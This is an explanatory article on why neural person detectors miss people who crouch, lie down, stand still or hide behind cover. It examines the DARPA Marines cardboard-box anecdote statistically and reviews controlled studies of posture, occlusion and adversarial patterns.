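# Unusual Postures, Slow Movement and Simple Concealment: Why Person Detectors Miss People

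## How a person detector decides, and what it learns from

A person detector is software that finds people in a camera image, draws a box around each of them and gives each box a numerical confidence score. Carmakers use detectors to brake for pedestrians, robot builders to keep machines away from workers, and security firms to watch fences and doors. Nearly all current detectors are neural networks, which learn what people look like from many thousands of photographs in which human annotators have drawn the boxes, rather than from hand-written rules.

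Because detectors learn this way, they can miss people who crawl, roll, crouch, carry something bulky or hide behind branches. The best-known case is the story of US Marines who fooled a detector in a test by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. A low-tech tactic is a change of posture, movement or covering that requires no computation and no knowledge of the detector. An optimized pattern is a printed or worn design computed to lower a detector's score for the person behind it.

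### From pixels to boxes

The network receives an image as a grid of pixel values. Layer by layer, it converts this grid into coarser grids called feature maps, in which each cell holds a list of numbers about the patch of image around it. Early layers respond to edges and textures, and later layers respond to larger arrangements, roughly on the scale of a head above shoulders. The later layers learn to respond to whatever arrangements help separate people from background in the training photographs, without anyone designing a feature for legs, for example.

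*Making an Invisibility Cloak* (Wu, Lim and colleagues, 2019) describes the next step, in which the detector places candidate boxes across a feature map. Each cell gets k boxes of several shapes and sizes, so a map of W × H cells yields W × H × k candidates. A 40 by 40 map with three boxes per cell, for example, yields 4,800. For every candidate, the network computes a score and a small correction that fits the box more tightly to the nearest object. A one-stage detector, such as the early models of the widely used YOLO ("You Only Look Once") family, assigns the category (person, dog, suitcase) in the same pass. A two-stage detector first scores each candidate for "objectness" (whether it holds any object at all) and passes only those with high scores to a second network for classification.

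Most candidates cover background and score close to zero. The software discards every candidate that scores below the confidence threshold, which the manufacturer or operator sets. Many boxes can still remain, because hundreds or thousands of candidates may overlap one person. A clean-up step called non-maximum suppression keeps the highest-scoring box, deletes the boxes that overlap it heavily, and repeats this with the next highest until one box per person is left.

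Some newer designs don't need the clean-up. Jocher, Qiu and colleagues (2026), who developed a recent YOLO model, write in *Ultralytics YOLO26* that most convolutional detectors still depend on it, while their model has a branch that outputs a single box per object directly. Detectors built on transformers, the architecture behind language models, also output one box per object. The difference matters little for missed people, because in all these designs a score has to clear a threshold, and the score comes from patterns in the training images.

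### Counting hits and misses

A predicted box counts as a hit if it overlaps the true box enough. Intersection over union (IoU) measures this overlap as the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. Suppose the true box is 50 pixels wide and 100 tall, and the predicted box has the same top and sides but is only 60 pixels tall. The boxes share 3,000 pixels and together cover 5,000, so the IoU is 0.6. A common requirement is an IoU of at least 0.5, which this box meets.

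Whether a detection counts as a hit or a miss can depend on how much overlap a study requires. *HitoMi-Cam* (Ono, 2025) tested a camera that detects clothing material and ignores body shape. In one photograph, an ordinary detector's box reached an IoU of 0.92, while the clothing camera's box reached only 0.35 because it left out the parts of the body without recognized clothing. Ono set the threshold at 0.2, arguing that a rescue team needs to know that somebody is there and can tolerate an imprecise outline. That seems fair for rescue work, but at a threshold of 0.5 the same box would be a miss, so miss rates from two studies are comparable only if their overlap rules match.

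Recall is the share of people present that the detector finds, and the miss rate is the rest. Agarwal, Sekar and Vemula (2026), in *Auditing Quality Filters for Long-Tail Human Data Curation*, report a recall of 87.5% on a set of construction photographs, with 112 of 128 people found and 16 missed. Recall ignores false boxes, so a detector that also boxed every shrub could score 100%. False boxes lower precision, which is the share of boxes that contain a person.

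Average precision (AP) combines precision and recall. Suppose a test set contains four people and the detector outputs five boxes. From highest score to lowest, the boxes contain a person, a person, a shrub, a person and a shrub. The fourth person gets no box. Precision at each newly found person is 1/1, 2/2 and 3/4, and the missed person contributes zero, so AP is (1 + 1 + 0.75 + 0) / 4, or about 69 on a scale of 0 to 100. Benchmarks differ in how they smooth the precision-recall curve and in the IoU a box needs to count as correct.

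AP has two weaknesses here. It averages over all thresholds, while an installed camera uses only one. It also averages over all people, so if crouching people make up 2% of a test set, a detector can miss every one of them and lose only about two points. *PoseTrans* (2022), a paper on locating body joints, criticizes ordinary AP for the same reason and proposes a version that gives rare poses more weight.

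Studies of optimized patterns often report an attack success rate instead, which is the share of test images in which a person counts as undetected under the study's own rule. If a volunteer wears a patterned shirt in 200 photographs and the detector fails to draw a box around him in 120, the rate is 60%. Wu and colleagues point out that this rate is easy to interpret but requires choosing a threshold, so they also report AP. The raw rate also includes misses that would have happened without the pattern. If the same detector misses him in 30 of 200 matching photographs in a plain shirt, the pattern accounts for about 45 of the 60 percentage points.

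### What the threshold buys and what it costs

Suppose the threshold is 0.45. A person walks upright past a camera and scores 0.85, then crouches in the same spot and scores 0.40. The software displays the standing detection but discards the crouching one. The operator's screen then looks as it would if nobody were there, even though the network produced a fairly strong candidate in the right place.

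Lowering the threshold to 0.35 makes the crouching person reappear, along with everything else that scores between 0.35 and 0.45, such as a fox, a shrub in the wind or a jacket on a fence. If each camera produces two nuisance alarms (alarms with a harmless cause) a day at the old threshold and thirty at the new one, a site with fifty cameras goes from 100 a day to 1,500, which is more than one a minute. An operator has to judge what caused each alarm, which security engineers call alarm assessment. Operators under that load may start to dismiss alarms without looking properly and miss a person the software detected.

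Agarwal and colleagues also ran their detector at a threshold of 0.45, which maximized F1, a single number that balances precision against recall, on 50 validation images. This is a sensible default, but it treats misses and false boxes as about equally important. Ono set every detector to 0.01, partly to compare recall fairly and partly because a rescue team cannot tolerate misses. A guarded site has to choose its own balance between misses and false boxes, but no workable threshold recovers a person whose best candidate box scores no higher than boxes on the grass.

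### What the training images contain

A crouch can lower the score by so many points because of the training distribution, which is the range of appearances, poses and scenes in the examples the detector learned from. Distribution shift is a mismatch between that range and what the camera records in use. A person in a posture that rarely appears in the examples is out of distribution, and the score for that person is partly guesswork because training corrected the network's errors only on the training examples.

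Many detectors start from COCO ("Common Objects in Context"), a large public set of everyday photographs from Microsoft. Ono cites *FollowMeUp Sports* (Huang, Sun and colleagues, 2019) for the statistic that about 85% of the people in COCO are upright, and uses it to explain why detectors fail on unusual postures. Huang and colleagues counted 102,495 people standing (84.53%) and 18,756 in other postures (15.47%), and described horizontal or uncommon poses as "extremely rare". They were working on locating body joints, a task related to detection, and they do not explain how they judged posture.

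Their two counts add up to 121,251 people. *WheelPose* (2024), a project on synthetic images of wheelchair users, reports 273,469 people in COCO, of whom 156,165 have labelled joints. The 85% therefore describes only about 44% of the people in COCO, presumably drawn from those with labelled joints.

Gupta and Malik (2015) got a rather different result in *Visual Semantic Role Labeling*, for which they paid workers to label what 16,199 people in COCO images were doing. The workers marked 8,716 people as standing (54%), 3,905 as sitting (24%) and 858 as lying (5%). These labels can overlap, and Gupta and Malik chose images to cover 26 actions and left out small bystanders, so 54% is no better an estimate for the whole of COCO. Still, 24% sitting is hard to reconcile with 15% in all postures other than standing, unless the samples differ a lot or Huang and colleagues counted some seated people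 as upright. The 26 actions do not include crouching or crawling.

It is safer to claim only that standing is common and that low or horizontal bodies are rare. *Describing Common Human Visual Actions in Images* (Ronchi and Perona, 2015) supports this general pattern. Ronchi and Perona compiled a list of 140 actions, labelled them in COCO images and found a long tail, with 90% of the actions supplying about 27% of the labels. They judged that COCO has enough examples to study 20 to 30 actions thoroughly.

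Automatic filtering can also make rare postures even rarer in the training set. Agarwal and colleagues, who build robots for solar construction sites, looked at a pipeline that automatically collects examples of people and drops those whose joints it cannot locate with confidence. Kneeling, squatting and deeply bent workers made up 84 of the 3,762 remaining examples, about 2%. Their share was under 1% in the company's own footage but over 10% in outside construction images. Four separate checks suggested that people in these low postures passed the filter at between a quarter and two thirds of the rate for everyone else. The researchers had not verified the checks on the rejected examples, so the size of the effect is uncertain, but all four indicated a lower pass rate for these postures.

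Postures that are scarce in training cause more misses in some detectors than in others. *TriSAR-3D and PaintFusion* (2026), a search-and-rescue study, found that detectors trained without any people lying down lost almost all their AP on such people, while most detectors' overall AP fell only modestly. Ono's own results, however, include a case that the 85% figure would not predict. He filmed himself moving through extreme postures and ran five sizes of YOLOv5 on the frames, all trained on the same COCO images. The largest scored an AP of 97.6, against 97.8 on ordinary scenes, while the smallest dropped from 86.4 to 76.2. The test covered only one man in 300 frames and used a lenient overlap rule, so it proves little about people in general.

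### Unfamiliar, hidden, or taken for something else

Stories about fooled detectors tend to run together three failures that have different causes.

In a posture failure, the camera has a clear view of the whole body, but the posture was rare in the network's training data. Agarwal and colleagues define their low poses by posture rather than visibility. In practice the two are hard to separate, because a person who crouches also takes up fewer pixels and hides some limbs behind others.

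Occlusion means that something blocks the camera's view of part of a person, whose posture may be ordinary. *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (2025) examines a range of pedestrian detectors and finds that hiding any joint raises the miss rate. At one setting, the average increase was 21.1 percentage points for lower-body joints, 12.2 for upper-body joints and 4.7 for the head. Detectors seem to rely heavily on the legs, which a parked car or low wall can hide. Training on more partly hidden people may help a network detect someone from the head and shoulders alone, but it cannot recover what the camera did not capture.

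When a person is entirely under a cardboard box, the image shows a cardboard box, and a detector that reports no person is correct about what is visible. COCO's 80 categories include suitcases but not cardboard boxes, so a detector limited to them may well output nothing. Where some category does roughly fit, the detector can produce a confident bounding box with the wrong label, which a system that passes on only the "person" category then discards. Ono turned that filter off to examine one detector's output on his simulated casualties, and found that it labelled the smaller one "dog" with high confidence. The casualties were clothes laid out on the ground with nobody in them, so the test shows how a detector can mislabel something but doesn't measure how often detectors miss real people. An operator could set an open-vocabulary detector, which takes its categories as typed words, to report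 cardboard boxes too. Somebody would still have to decide that a moving box is suspicious, and movement only shows up over several frames, which video alarms handle with their own rules.

An optimized pattern does not depend on any of these conditions. The wearer can stand upright, in plain view, in a posture that is common in the training set. The only change is a patch of pixels computed to lower the scores of an actual detector, either the target or a stand-in for it. The pattern has to suppress every candidate box for the person at once, because if it suppresses only the best one, non-maximum suppression keeps the next best and the person is still detected. Wu and colleagues give this as the reason detectors are harder to fool than programs that assign one label to a whole image.

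Their controls help separate the effect of the computed pattern from the effect of covering part of the body. An older detector, YOLOv2, scored an AP of 63.6 on people in unaltered images. A plain grey rectangle over each person lowered that to 48.0, and a pattern computed against the same detector lowered it to 10.7. The grey rectangle only blocks part of the body, so about 16 of the 53 points lost come from occlusion and the other 37 from the pattern's design. In these tests, software pasted the rectangles onto digital photographs; folds, lighting and distance also affect a printed shirt.

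## The Marines and the DARPA detector: what the account establishes

In the best-known story about a fooled person detector, eight US Marines approached a robot built to detect people, some of them rolling along the ground or hiding under a cardboard box, and the robot's software missed all eight. The story comes from Phil Root, an Army officer who managed the research program at DARPA. Paul Scharre, an Army veteran and former Pentagon policy analyst, made it public in his book *Four Battlegrounds* (2023). The account includes no control like the plain grey rectangle that Wu and colleagues tested.

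### Six days of walking, then a game

DARPA wanted software that could warn an infantry squad in a city when people were approaching, according to Task & Purpose's *Marines outwitted an AI security camera by hiding in a cardboard box*, the fullest press account. Root told Scharre that a tank looks like a tank even when it moves, while a person looks different when walking, standing or carrying a weapon. To collect training data, a squad of Marines spent six days walking around in front of the system.

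On the seventh day, Root tested the robot with a contest. It stood in the middle of a traffic circle, and any Marine who touched it without being detected would win. Eight tried, and by Root's account the software detected none of them.

PC Gamer's *Marines use Metal Gear cardboard box trick to fool AI robot* quotes much of the passage. Two Marines somersaulted for 300 metres. Two more hid under a cardboard box, giggling loudly enough for bystanders to hear. Another stripped a fir tree and walked behind the branches, with little more than his smile showing.

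That accounts for five men. The widely quoted passages leave out the other three, who may have copied their comrades or tried something less funny. They may also have simply walked up to the robot. If so, the detector missed people walking, the one thing it had been trained to detect, and the somersaults explain much less of its failure.

The three known tactics also exploit different weaknesses. The somersaulting Marines were in plain view, but the six days of training footage showed people walking, so the detector failed on an unfamiliar posture. The fir branches caused an occlusion failure by hiding most of a man who was walking upright. The box may have hidden two people completely, in which case extra footage of people in odd postures would not have helped. Scharre attributes all three failures to distribution shift, but that explanation fits the somersaults best.

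### Squad X and the missing date

In Business Insider's *Marines fooled a DARPA robot by hiding in a cardboard box* (2023), a DARPA spokesperson said the story appeared to refer to "an early prototype test" in the Squad X Core Technologies program. This is the only official identification of the test, and the spokesperson based it on press excerpts, having not read the book.

DARPA announced the program's first contracts in *Squad X Core Technologies Takes First Steps toward Improving Capabilities* (2015). Nine organizations were to develop lightweight equipment for soldiers on foot, including sensors that detect threats automatically. C4ISRNET (2015) gives the intended sensing range as 1,000 metres. The distance the somersaulting Marines covered was well within that 2015 goal, but the prototype they faced may have had a different range.

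None of the press accounts gives a date for the test, but it must have followed the contracts of December 2015. In October 2017, DARPA's *The squad transformer* (2017) described the program's first manager, Christopher Orlowski, as at the end of his tenure. Root was managing the program by November 2018 and, according to DARPA's *Philip Root*, moved to another office in June 2019. Since Root recalls the contest as something he wanted to try, a date between late 2017 and mid-2019 seems most likely. DARPA's *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2018) fits this guess, because it includes plans for experiments with operational units in the 2018 and 2019 fiscal years. But Root could have run the contest before he formally took over.

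The story probably does not describe the tests with Marine squads at Twentynine Palms, California, reported in DARPA's *Squad X Improves Situational Awareness, Coordination for Dismounted Units* (2018). Those tests lasted a week, which matches the story's six days of walking and one day of games, but they belonged to Squad X Experimentation, the program that followed Core Technologies. The story also includes a fir tree, which would be hard to find in the terrain there. DARPA's *With Squad X, Dismounted Units Partner with AI to Dominate Battlespace* (2019), which covers further tests at the same base, describes natural desert and mock city blocks.

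Neither release mentions the contest or gives a detection rate. The closest statement is in the 2019 release, where Andrew Hall, a Marine staff sergeant who advised the program, says that experiments let Marines start to learn what the technology can't do.

No public technical report on the contest appears to exist either. The nearest candidates come from Kitware, a computer vision company and one of the nine contractors, which also included Lockheed Martin and Raytheon. Kitware describes THREAT X, a system for Squad X Core Technologies that used deep learning to detect people through cheap cameras on drones, ground robots and squad members. Kitware's *Keith Fieldhouse*, a profile of the chief engineer for the program's sensing work, lists several related papers, including one from 2019 on combining different kinds of detection on an unmanned ground vehicle. No public source connects any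 of this work to the robot in the traffic circle.

How we interpret the misses depends on the robot's design. In an interview with Stone in *Knock, knock. Who's there?*, Root described ground robots that combined infrared images, motion detection and still pictures, and that engineers had trained to prioritize doors and windows. If the Marines' robot had working motion detection, it should have detected the movement of a cardboard box crossing a road. Either the prototype lacked motion detection, the feature failed, or the players counted only an explicit detection of a person. Each possibility would need a different fix, and we can't tell from Root's account which is right.

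### How the story changed in the retelling

Shashank Joshi, defence editor of *The Economist*, posted an excerpt from the book on Twitter on 18 January 2023, almost six weeks before publication. By the next day, the story was enough of a joke online that Know Your Meme, an encyclopedia of internet culture, had an entry on it, *The Marines Once Beat AI Detection By Hiding In Cardboard Boxes* (2023). Many later articles relied on Joshi's excerpt. All the articles trace back to Scharre's book, which relies on Root for these events.

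"Robot" is Root's own word, but the press changed the robot's status. Business Insider's opening line turned DARPA's "early prototype" into "state-of-the-art robots" in use at the Pentagon, even though the same article includes DARPA's reply. Futurism also wrote of several robots and contrasted the cardboard box with "billions of taxpayer dollars". A reader of either opening would assume that the military was relying on the machine.

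Task & Purpose's headline called the detector a security camera, though it was a mobile prototype for infantry squads. Scharre's own think tank, the Center for a New American Security, kept that headline when it reposted the opening of Hauptman's article (2023). The change matters because many people own or depend on security cameras. The contest involved no fence, alarm system or guard judging alarms on a screen, so its result may or may not carry over to a camera at a warehouse.

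Cryer's *Two marines fooled a military AI using a classic Metal Gear Solid* calls the detector a "targeting system" and mentions two Marines in the headline, though Root described eight. Nothing in Root's story involves aiming a weapon, and he said in the 2019 release that a human would be involved in any lethal action. Kotaku made a harmless change, turning the somersaults into cartwheels.

The discrepancy about the trees is more serious. Task & Purpose describes the Marines as standing behind a tree, but the Marine in Root's story carried branches and walked with them. A tree trunk would have hidden him from the camera completely, and a human lookout in the same place would have missed him too. When he walked behind a bundle of branches with his face showing, the software had at least something to detect.

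Scharre told Task & Purpose that AI was advancing rapidly and that the result did not indicate what the technology could do in 2023. If the contest took place before Root changed offices, it was already more than three and a half years old by then. Business Insider and Futurism also acknowledged that DARPA might have improved the system since the contest.

### What nobody reported measuring

Root was well placed to know what happened and had little reason to invent a failure in his own program, and "eight out of eight" is easy to remember. But Task & Purpose introduces him as deputy director of DARPA's Defense Sciences Office, a post he took in June 2019, so he probably told the story months or years after the event. Because it makes a good story, details that complicate it may have been lost in the retelling. Even if every word is accurate, the public accounts leave out several facts needed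 to interpret the eight misses.

The most important missing detail is how well the detector did with people walking upright on the same day. If it missed 90% of approaches however people moved, eight straight misses would happen about 43% of the time (0.9 multiplied by itself eight times). If it missed only 5% of upright walkers, eight straight misses would be practically impossible unless the tactics had some effect. Scharre says the engineers had trained the system to detect walking people, but he gives no measurement of how well it did so.

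Having three more Marines simply walk upright to the robot would have provided a control and taken only a few minutes. Suppose the robot had detected all three, and the contest counts as six separate approaches, all missed. If the manner of approach made no difference, the three detections would fall on exactly the three upright walkers in only 1 of the 84 possible arrangements. The engineers may have seen the software detect walkers all week and thought it too obvious to mention, which would be reassuring, but nobody has published it.

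The confidence threshold is missing too, so we can't tell whether a lower setting would have caught the somersaulting Marines. No one reports how many false alarms the robot produced, either. A broken detector would also have missed the eight Marines, so a count of misses means little without some evidence that the detector was working and that its alarms were usable.

It is also unclear what counted as a detection. A 300-metre approach gives a camera many chances to detect someone. If the software examined one image per second for five minutes and had an independent 1% chance of detecting the Marine in each, he would go undetected only about 5% of the time. Missing someone for an entire approach is therefore a worse failure than missing him in one photograph. However, the chances are not really independent, since one second of somersaulting looks much like the next. Some systems also wait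 for several detections in a row before raising an alarm.

Six days of training data, at one image per second for eight hours a day, would come to 172,800 images. But most would be nearly identical to the images before and after them, and together they would show perhaps a dozen people, presumably dressed much alike, walking around in one place. It is not known whether DARPA's contractor started from a network already trained on a more varied collection, such as COCO. If it did, the network's training included some images of people sitting and lying down, so lack of exposure to those postures is a weaker explanation for the failure.

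The Marines' tactics required no computation, but they also knew more about the detector than a stranger would. They had spent days walking in front of it, so they could guess that it had learned to detect walking. They may also have watched its output, though no account mentions this.

Scharre writes that a human would easily have seen through these tricks. This is probably true at close range, since Root could hear the giggling and see the smile. But the human observers knew that eight Marines were coming, and nobody tested a lookout who had no warning and had been watching an empty road for hours.

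### The arithmetic of eight misses

Eight misses in a row do provide some evidence about the detector's miss rate. Let p be the probability that the detector misses one playful approach of this kind, and suppose for now that the eight approaches were independent. The probability of missing all eight is then p⁸. At p = 0.5 this is 1 in 256, so the result is hard to reconcile with a detector that catches half of such approaches. At p = 0.69 it is about 5%.

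If a detector misses all n of n independent approaches, the usual one-sided 95% lower bound on its miss rate is 0.05 to the power 1/n, the smallest miss rate that would produce that result at least 5% of the time. For eight approaches the bound is 69%, so the result is compatible with a detector that catches nearly a third of such approaches.

But the eight results were not independent. The software could hardly detect one of the two men under the box without detecting the other, and the two somersaulting Marines may well have moved as a pair too. Counting each pair once leaves six approaches, if the three unknown Marines each went alone.

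| Approaches counted as independent | Number | Lower bound on the miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| Every Marine separately | 8 | 69% |
| The box pair counted once | 7 | 65% |
| Both pairs counted once | 6 | 61% |
| Only the three tactics described in public | 3 | 37% |
| One tactic alone, such as the box | 1 | 5% |

The most reasonable reading seems to be six approaches and a bound of 61%. The tactics surely had different miss rates, but the bound still applies to their average. For any given average, an unbroken run of misses is most likely when all the rates are equal, so unequal rates make a low average harder to defend.

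The cardboard box is the most famous part of the story, but as far as anyone has reported, it worked only once. A detector that catches people under boxes 19 times out of 20 could still have missed that one. The account is fairly good evidence that unusual approaches as a group defeated this prototype, but it provides almost no evidence about any particular trick.

Even the 61% figure holds only if the six approaches shared no common cause of failure. They all faced the same robot, presumably running the same software, on the same day. A wrong setting or a loose cable would have caused all the misses, and the contest would then amount to a single observation. The account is also subject to selection bias. People repeat the story because the Marines won completely and the details are funny. If the detector had caught five of the eight, the story might never have reached a book, and nobody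 knows how many less entertaining contests took place.

### Brittle by nature, or badly trained?

Scharre told Task & Purpose that algorithms are brittle and that there will always be edge cases. He warns against mistaking performance for competence, which means assuming that software that does one task well also understands the context of that task. His stronger argument is that a military detector operates among people who want to defeat it and can change their behaviour after the engineers have finished training it. They can look for behaviour the training set doesn't cover, such as crawling if it covers only walking.

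DARPA's reply suggests a narrower reading, that the detector was an early prototype with a poor training set and that the engineers then improved it. Some of the evidence on posture fits this reading. For example, the largest detector scored well in Ono's small test, and detection failed severely in the search-and-rescue study when the training data left out people lying down. A detector trained only on walking Marines would have a far wider gap in its training than that, and nobody would sell one today as a finished product.

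The narrower reading is better for judging the size of the effect. The 61% figure describes a single machine whose training nearly guaranteed trouble with somersaults, and it would be a mistake to apply it to a current detector or a guarded site. Scharre's argument about opponents still holds, but it rests on how opponents behave and would be just as strong if the Marines had lost. It also leaves open how much harder each new trick makes an intruder's task. If better training forces an intruder to replace a somersault with something slow, conspicuous or exhausting, the detector has improved a good deal, even though edge cases remain.

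A second contest against an improved detector would have helped to decide between the readings. DARPA's spokesperson told Business Insider that in the next experiment the team demonstrated detection that "exceeded expectations in a far more challenging environment", but gave no figures and did not say whether anyone in that experiment was trying to avoid detection. If the people in it were only walking, good results in harder terrain would show progress in detecting walkers, but not in detecting people who somersault, disguise themselves with branches or hide under a box. DARPA now lists Squad X as complete and has published no account of a second contest.

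## Controlled experiments on posture

DARPA's contest doesn't show how much the somersaults contributed to the robot's failure, because nobody reported how often it detected Marines who walked up to it normally. Controlled experiments include such a baseline. Researchers change people's posture, keep everything else as similar as they can, and count how many more people the detector misses.

Two studies from 2026 tested the effect of posture under fairly strict controls. One removed a posture from the training examples, and the other rendered the same construction sites with workers in different positions. The rest of the evidence is less controlled, and some of it supports the opposite conclusion. Nobody appears to have published a test of a current detector on people crawling or rolling, so this section uses results for lying, kneeling and bending as substitutes for what the Marines did.

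### Training without anyone lying down

*TriSAR-3D and PaintFusion* contains the clearest test of how detectors perform when a posture is missing from their training data. Robotics researchers at the Technical University of Darmstadt recorded people standing, walking, sitting and lying, indoors and outdoors, by day and at night. They trained ten detectors on the recordings, trained the same ten again without the people lying down, and tested both versions on the same people.

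All ten detectors rely on LiDAR rather than a camera alone. LiDAR is a scanner that sweeps laser pulses across a scene and measures the distance to whatever reflects them, producing a cloud of points in space. Six of the ten also use colour images, thermal images or both. The detectors output three-dimensional boxes, so IoU is calculated from volumes instead of areas, and a hit requires an IoU of at least 0.5.

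| Detector | Sensors | Overall AP, with and without lying people in training | AP on people lying down, with and without |
|---|---|---|---|
| CenterPoint | LiDAR | 53.4 / 49.4 | 23.8 / 0.1 |
| PV-RCNN | LiDAR | 38.6 / 39.7 | 12.0 / 0.3 |
| BEVFusion | LiDAR, colour | 60.5 / 54.8 | 22.3 / 0.2 |
| Thermal PointPainting | LiDAR, thermal | 52.2 / 39.7 | 2.9 / 0.0 |
| PaintFusion | LiDAR, colour, thermal | 65.4 / 62.4 | 18.4 / 0.2 |

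CenterPoint's AP on people lying down fell from 23.8 to 0.1, while its overall AP fell only from 53.4 to 49.4. The other nine detectors' AP on people lying down also fell sharply, to 0.3 or lower. Overall AP fell by about five points on average.

This can be hard to see in an overall score. Suppose a test includes 1,000 people, 100 of them lying down. A detector trained on the full data finds 600 of the upright people and 40 of those lying down. When trained without people lying down, it finds the same 600 upright people and nobody lying down. Overall recall drops from 64% to 60%, which could pass for ordinary variation between training runs, while recall on people lying down drops from 40% to zero. If a posture is uncommon in the test and the detector already handled it badly, missing every instance of it can't lower overall recall much.

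PV-RCNN is the most awkward case because its overall AP rose by about a point while its AP on lying people fell from 12.0 to 0.3. An engineer choosing between the two versions by overall score would have picked the one that misses nearly everyone on the ground.

Even with full training, the detectors did poorly on people lying down. CenterPoint scored best, at 23.8, and three of the ten detectors scored below 4. The test conditions were also fairly easy. The researchers cut each recording into pieces of 10 to 50 seconds, with a one-second gap at each cut, and divided the pieces between the training and test sets, so the same person in the same corridor could appear in both. They also excluded anyone who reflected fewer than five laser points. A body on the floor has little height for a LiDAR scanner to pick up and may blend into debris, so some of this difficulty may not apply to a colour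 camera.

The near-zero scores may also overstate the failure. A detector that has learned only upright bodies may draw an upright box in the right place. If a lying person's true box is 1.8 metres long, 0.6 wide and 0.4 high, and the predicted box has the same centre but is 0.6 metres long, 0.6 wide and 1.8 high, their IoU is about 0.15. The test counts that as a miss, though a rescue robot would still have driven to the right place. *TriSAR-3D and PaintFusion* does not report how often this happened.

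The interpretation also depends on how the researchers removed the lying people. They trained on "a subset from which all lying instances are removed", which could mean that they dropped every frame containing a lying person, so the detectors had no training examples of the posture. It could also mean that they deleted only the labels, which would have left the people in the frames as unmarked background and penalized the detectors for drawing boxes around them. Deleting labels would come closer to training a detector to ignore people on the ground, and it resembles what happens when human annotators overlook someone.

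The researchers conclude that the composition of the training set matters more than the choice of detector, but their results seem to support this only in part. Every detector failed when the training set contained no lying people, so those examples are necessary. When they were included, scores on lying people still ranged from 1.6 to 23.8 depending on the detector, a spread about as large as CenterPoint's entire loss.

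The smaller differences between postures are less reliable. When lying people were removed from the training set, PointPainting's AP on standing people rose from 23.9 to 40.1, while another detector, PointPillars, fell from 20.6 to 8.3, even though both had standing people in training throughout. The study reports no repeated training runs, so it is unclear how much of this is chance. The collapse on lying people is unlikely to be chance because it happened all ten times.

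### The same workers, standing and kneeling

Agarwal and colleagues kept the training set the same and changed the poses of the people in the test images. They rendered 200 construction scenes with virtual workers standing upright, then rendered them again with the same workers in poses copied from real workers, such as kneeling or bending over. The cameras, the lighting and each worker's location stayed the same. The comparison covers the 968 people who appear in every version of the scenes.

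The detector, the small model YOLO11s, found 54.6% of the standing workers. Changing the pose cut recall by about 17 percentage points (95% interval 14 to 20), so the detector missed roughly 165 more people. The paper gives a single figure for all the poses, so we can't compare kneeling with bending.

In an earlier step of the experiment, the researchers replaced one set of human models with another while keeping everyone standing. Recall rose by about 17 points, so changing the models mattered as much as making the virtual workers kneel. The comparison of poses is still fair because it uses the same models for both. But the absolute numbers mean little outside the simulation, since the same detector found 87.5% of the people in real photographs and barely more than half of the upright virtual ones.

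A kneeling person also takes up less height in the image than someone standing in the same spot, and detectors tend to miss small figures because those figures contain fewer pixels. Even a detector with no particular trouble with kneeling would therefore lose recall if everyone in the scene knelt. This makes size a confound, meaning a second difference that changes along with the one under study.

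To separate the effect of posture from that of height, the researchers selected 130 people who overlapped little with anyone else and were not cut off at the edge of the image. They then matched the heights, once by shrinking the standing figures and once by enlarging the posed ones.

| Comparison (130 people) | Recall lost, in percentage points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original sizes | 29.2 | 20.8 to 38.1 |
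| Standing figures shrunk to match | 17.7 | 10.2 to 25.6 |
| Posed figures enlarged to match | 24.6 | 16.4 to 33.3 |

Size therefore accounts for between a sixth and two fifths of the gap, and most of the loss remains at equal height. The split is rough because the intervals are wide.

Size may explain even less of the difference than the height-matched tests suggest. In the paper's two example photographs, a kneeling worker's box is 0.60 times as wide as it is tall, and a standing worker's is 0.37 times. At a height of 100 pixels, the kneeling worker's box covers 6,000 pixels and the standing worker's covers 3,700. If these examples are typical, the posed figure occupied more of the image in both matched tests, and the detector still missed it more often.

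That leaves posture, broadly defined, as the most likely cause. A kneeling worker has a different outline, his own arms and thighs hide parts of his body, and he may also be lower behind a stack of panels. The researchers acknowledge that matching the height does not control for outline or visibility, so the remaining 18 or 25 points reflect both an unfamiliar shape and some occlusion.

The detector's training limits how far the result applies. YOLO11s had been trained on COCO, and the researchers then fine-tuned it (trained it further) on 200 images from a public construction dataset, with 536 boxes around people. A set that small contains few low poses, and fine-tuning on a narrow set can weaken what a network learned from a broad one. If that happened here, the fine-tuning caused part of the loss, and a detector with better training would do better. Running the original COCO version on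 the same scenes would have helped to settle this, but the paper does not report that test.

The researchers ran a partial check with OWLv2, an open-vocabulary detector, which they prompted with the words "person" and "worker" and did not fine-tune. OWLv2 lost 14.7 points over all 968 people when the poses changed, and 10.0 points at matched height. On the 130 selected people, its intervals include zero, so that smaller test can't confirm the effect. The direction of the loss probably doesn't depend on the 200 images, but its size may.

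### Legs together, arms straight

Both experiments compare upright people with people near the ground. *Beyond Overall Accuracy*, the 2025 study of hidden joints in pedestrians, also compares upright people with one another. The study tested eight detectors on street photographs from 31 European cities, in which annotators had marked the joints of 194,909 pedestrians. A program sorted the pedestrians by stance, counting legs as together if both knees were nearly straight and the legs were nearly parallel or crossed low down. This stance usually means that someone is standing still.

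At a confidence threshold of 0.25, the detectors missed 22.5% of all pedestrians on average. They missed people whose legs were together 6.8 percentage points more often than people whose legs were apart or bent. This gap barely changed when the researchers excluded people shorter than 110 pixels, so size does not explain it.

Rarity doesn't explain the misses well either. About 39% of the pedestrians had their legs together, so that posture isn't unusual. Rarity explains the results for arms even less well. Three quarters of the pedestrians had straight elbows, yet the detectors missed them 4.9 points more often than people with a bent elbow. These shares come from the test photographs and may differ in the training data, but straight arms can't be rare in any large collection of pedestrians. A more plausible guess is that parted legs or a bent arm make a person's outline more distinctive,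 while someone standing straight looks more like a post. The detectors also missed people seen from the side 6.3 points more often than people seen from behind, which fits this guess because a side view is narrower.

The LiDAR study's results show a similar pattern, which the paper does not discuss. With full training, all ten detectors scored lower on standing people than on walking people. CenterPoint's AP was 21.9 for standing people and 62.5 for walking people. Part of that difference may come from the scoring, since the same number of false boxes lowers AP more for a group with fewer people. Still, two studies with different sensors suggest that standing people are harder to detect than walking people, even though standing upright is supposedly an easy posture to detect.

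The street detectors drew boxes around some of the people counted as missed. For YOLOv12-X, a large model trained on COCO, the gap between people with legs together and others was 4.6 points when the researchers accepted boxes with any score, 12.1 points at a threshold of 0.25, and 15.7 points at 0.75. So the network often drew a box in the right place but scored it too low to pass the threshold.

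The gap varied between detectors. At a threshold of 0.5, it was 14.8 points for YOLOv12-X and 2.1 points for Cascade R-CNN, which was trained specifically on pedestrians and missed the fewest people overall. Fine-tuning the small YOLOv12 on pedestrian photographs also narrowed its gap. Results from a general detector trained only on COCO may therefore be a poor guide to how well a specialized one can perform.

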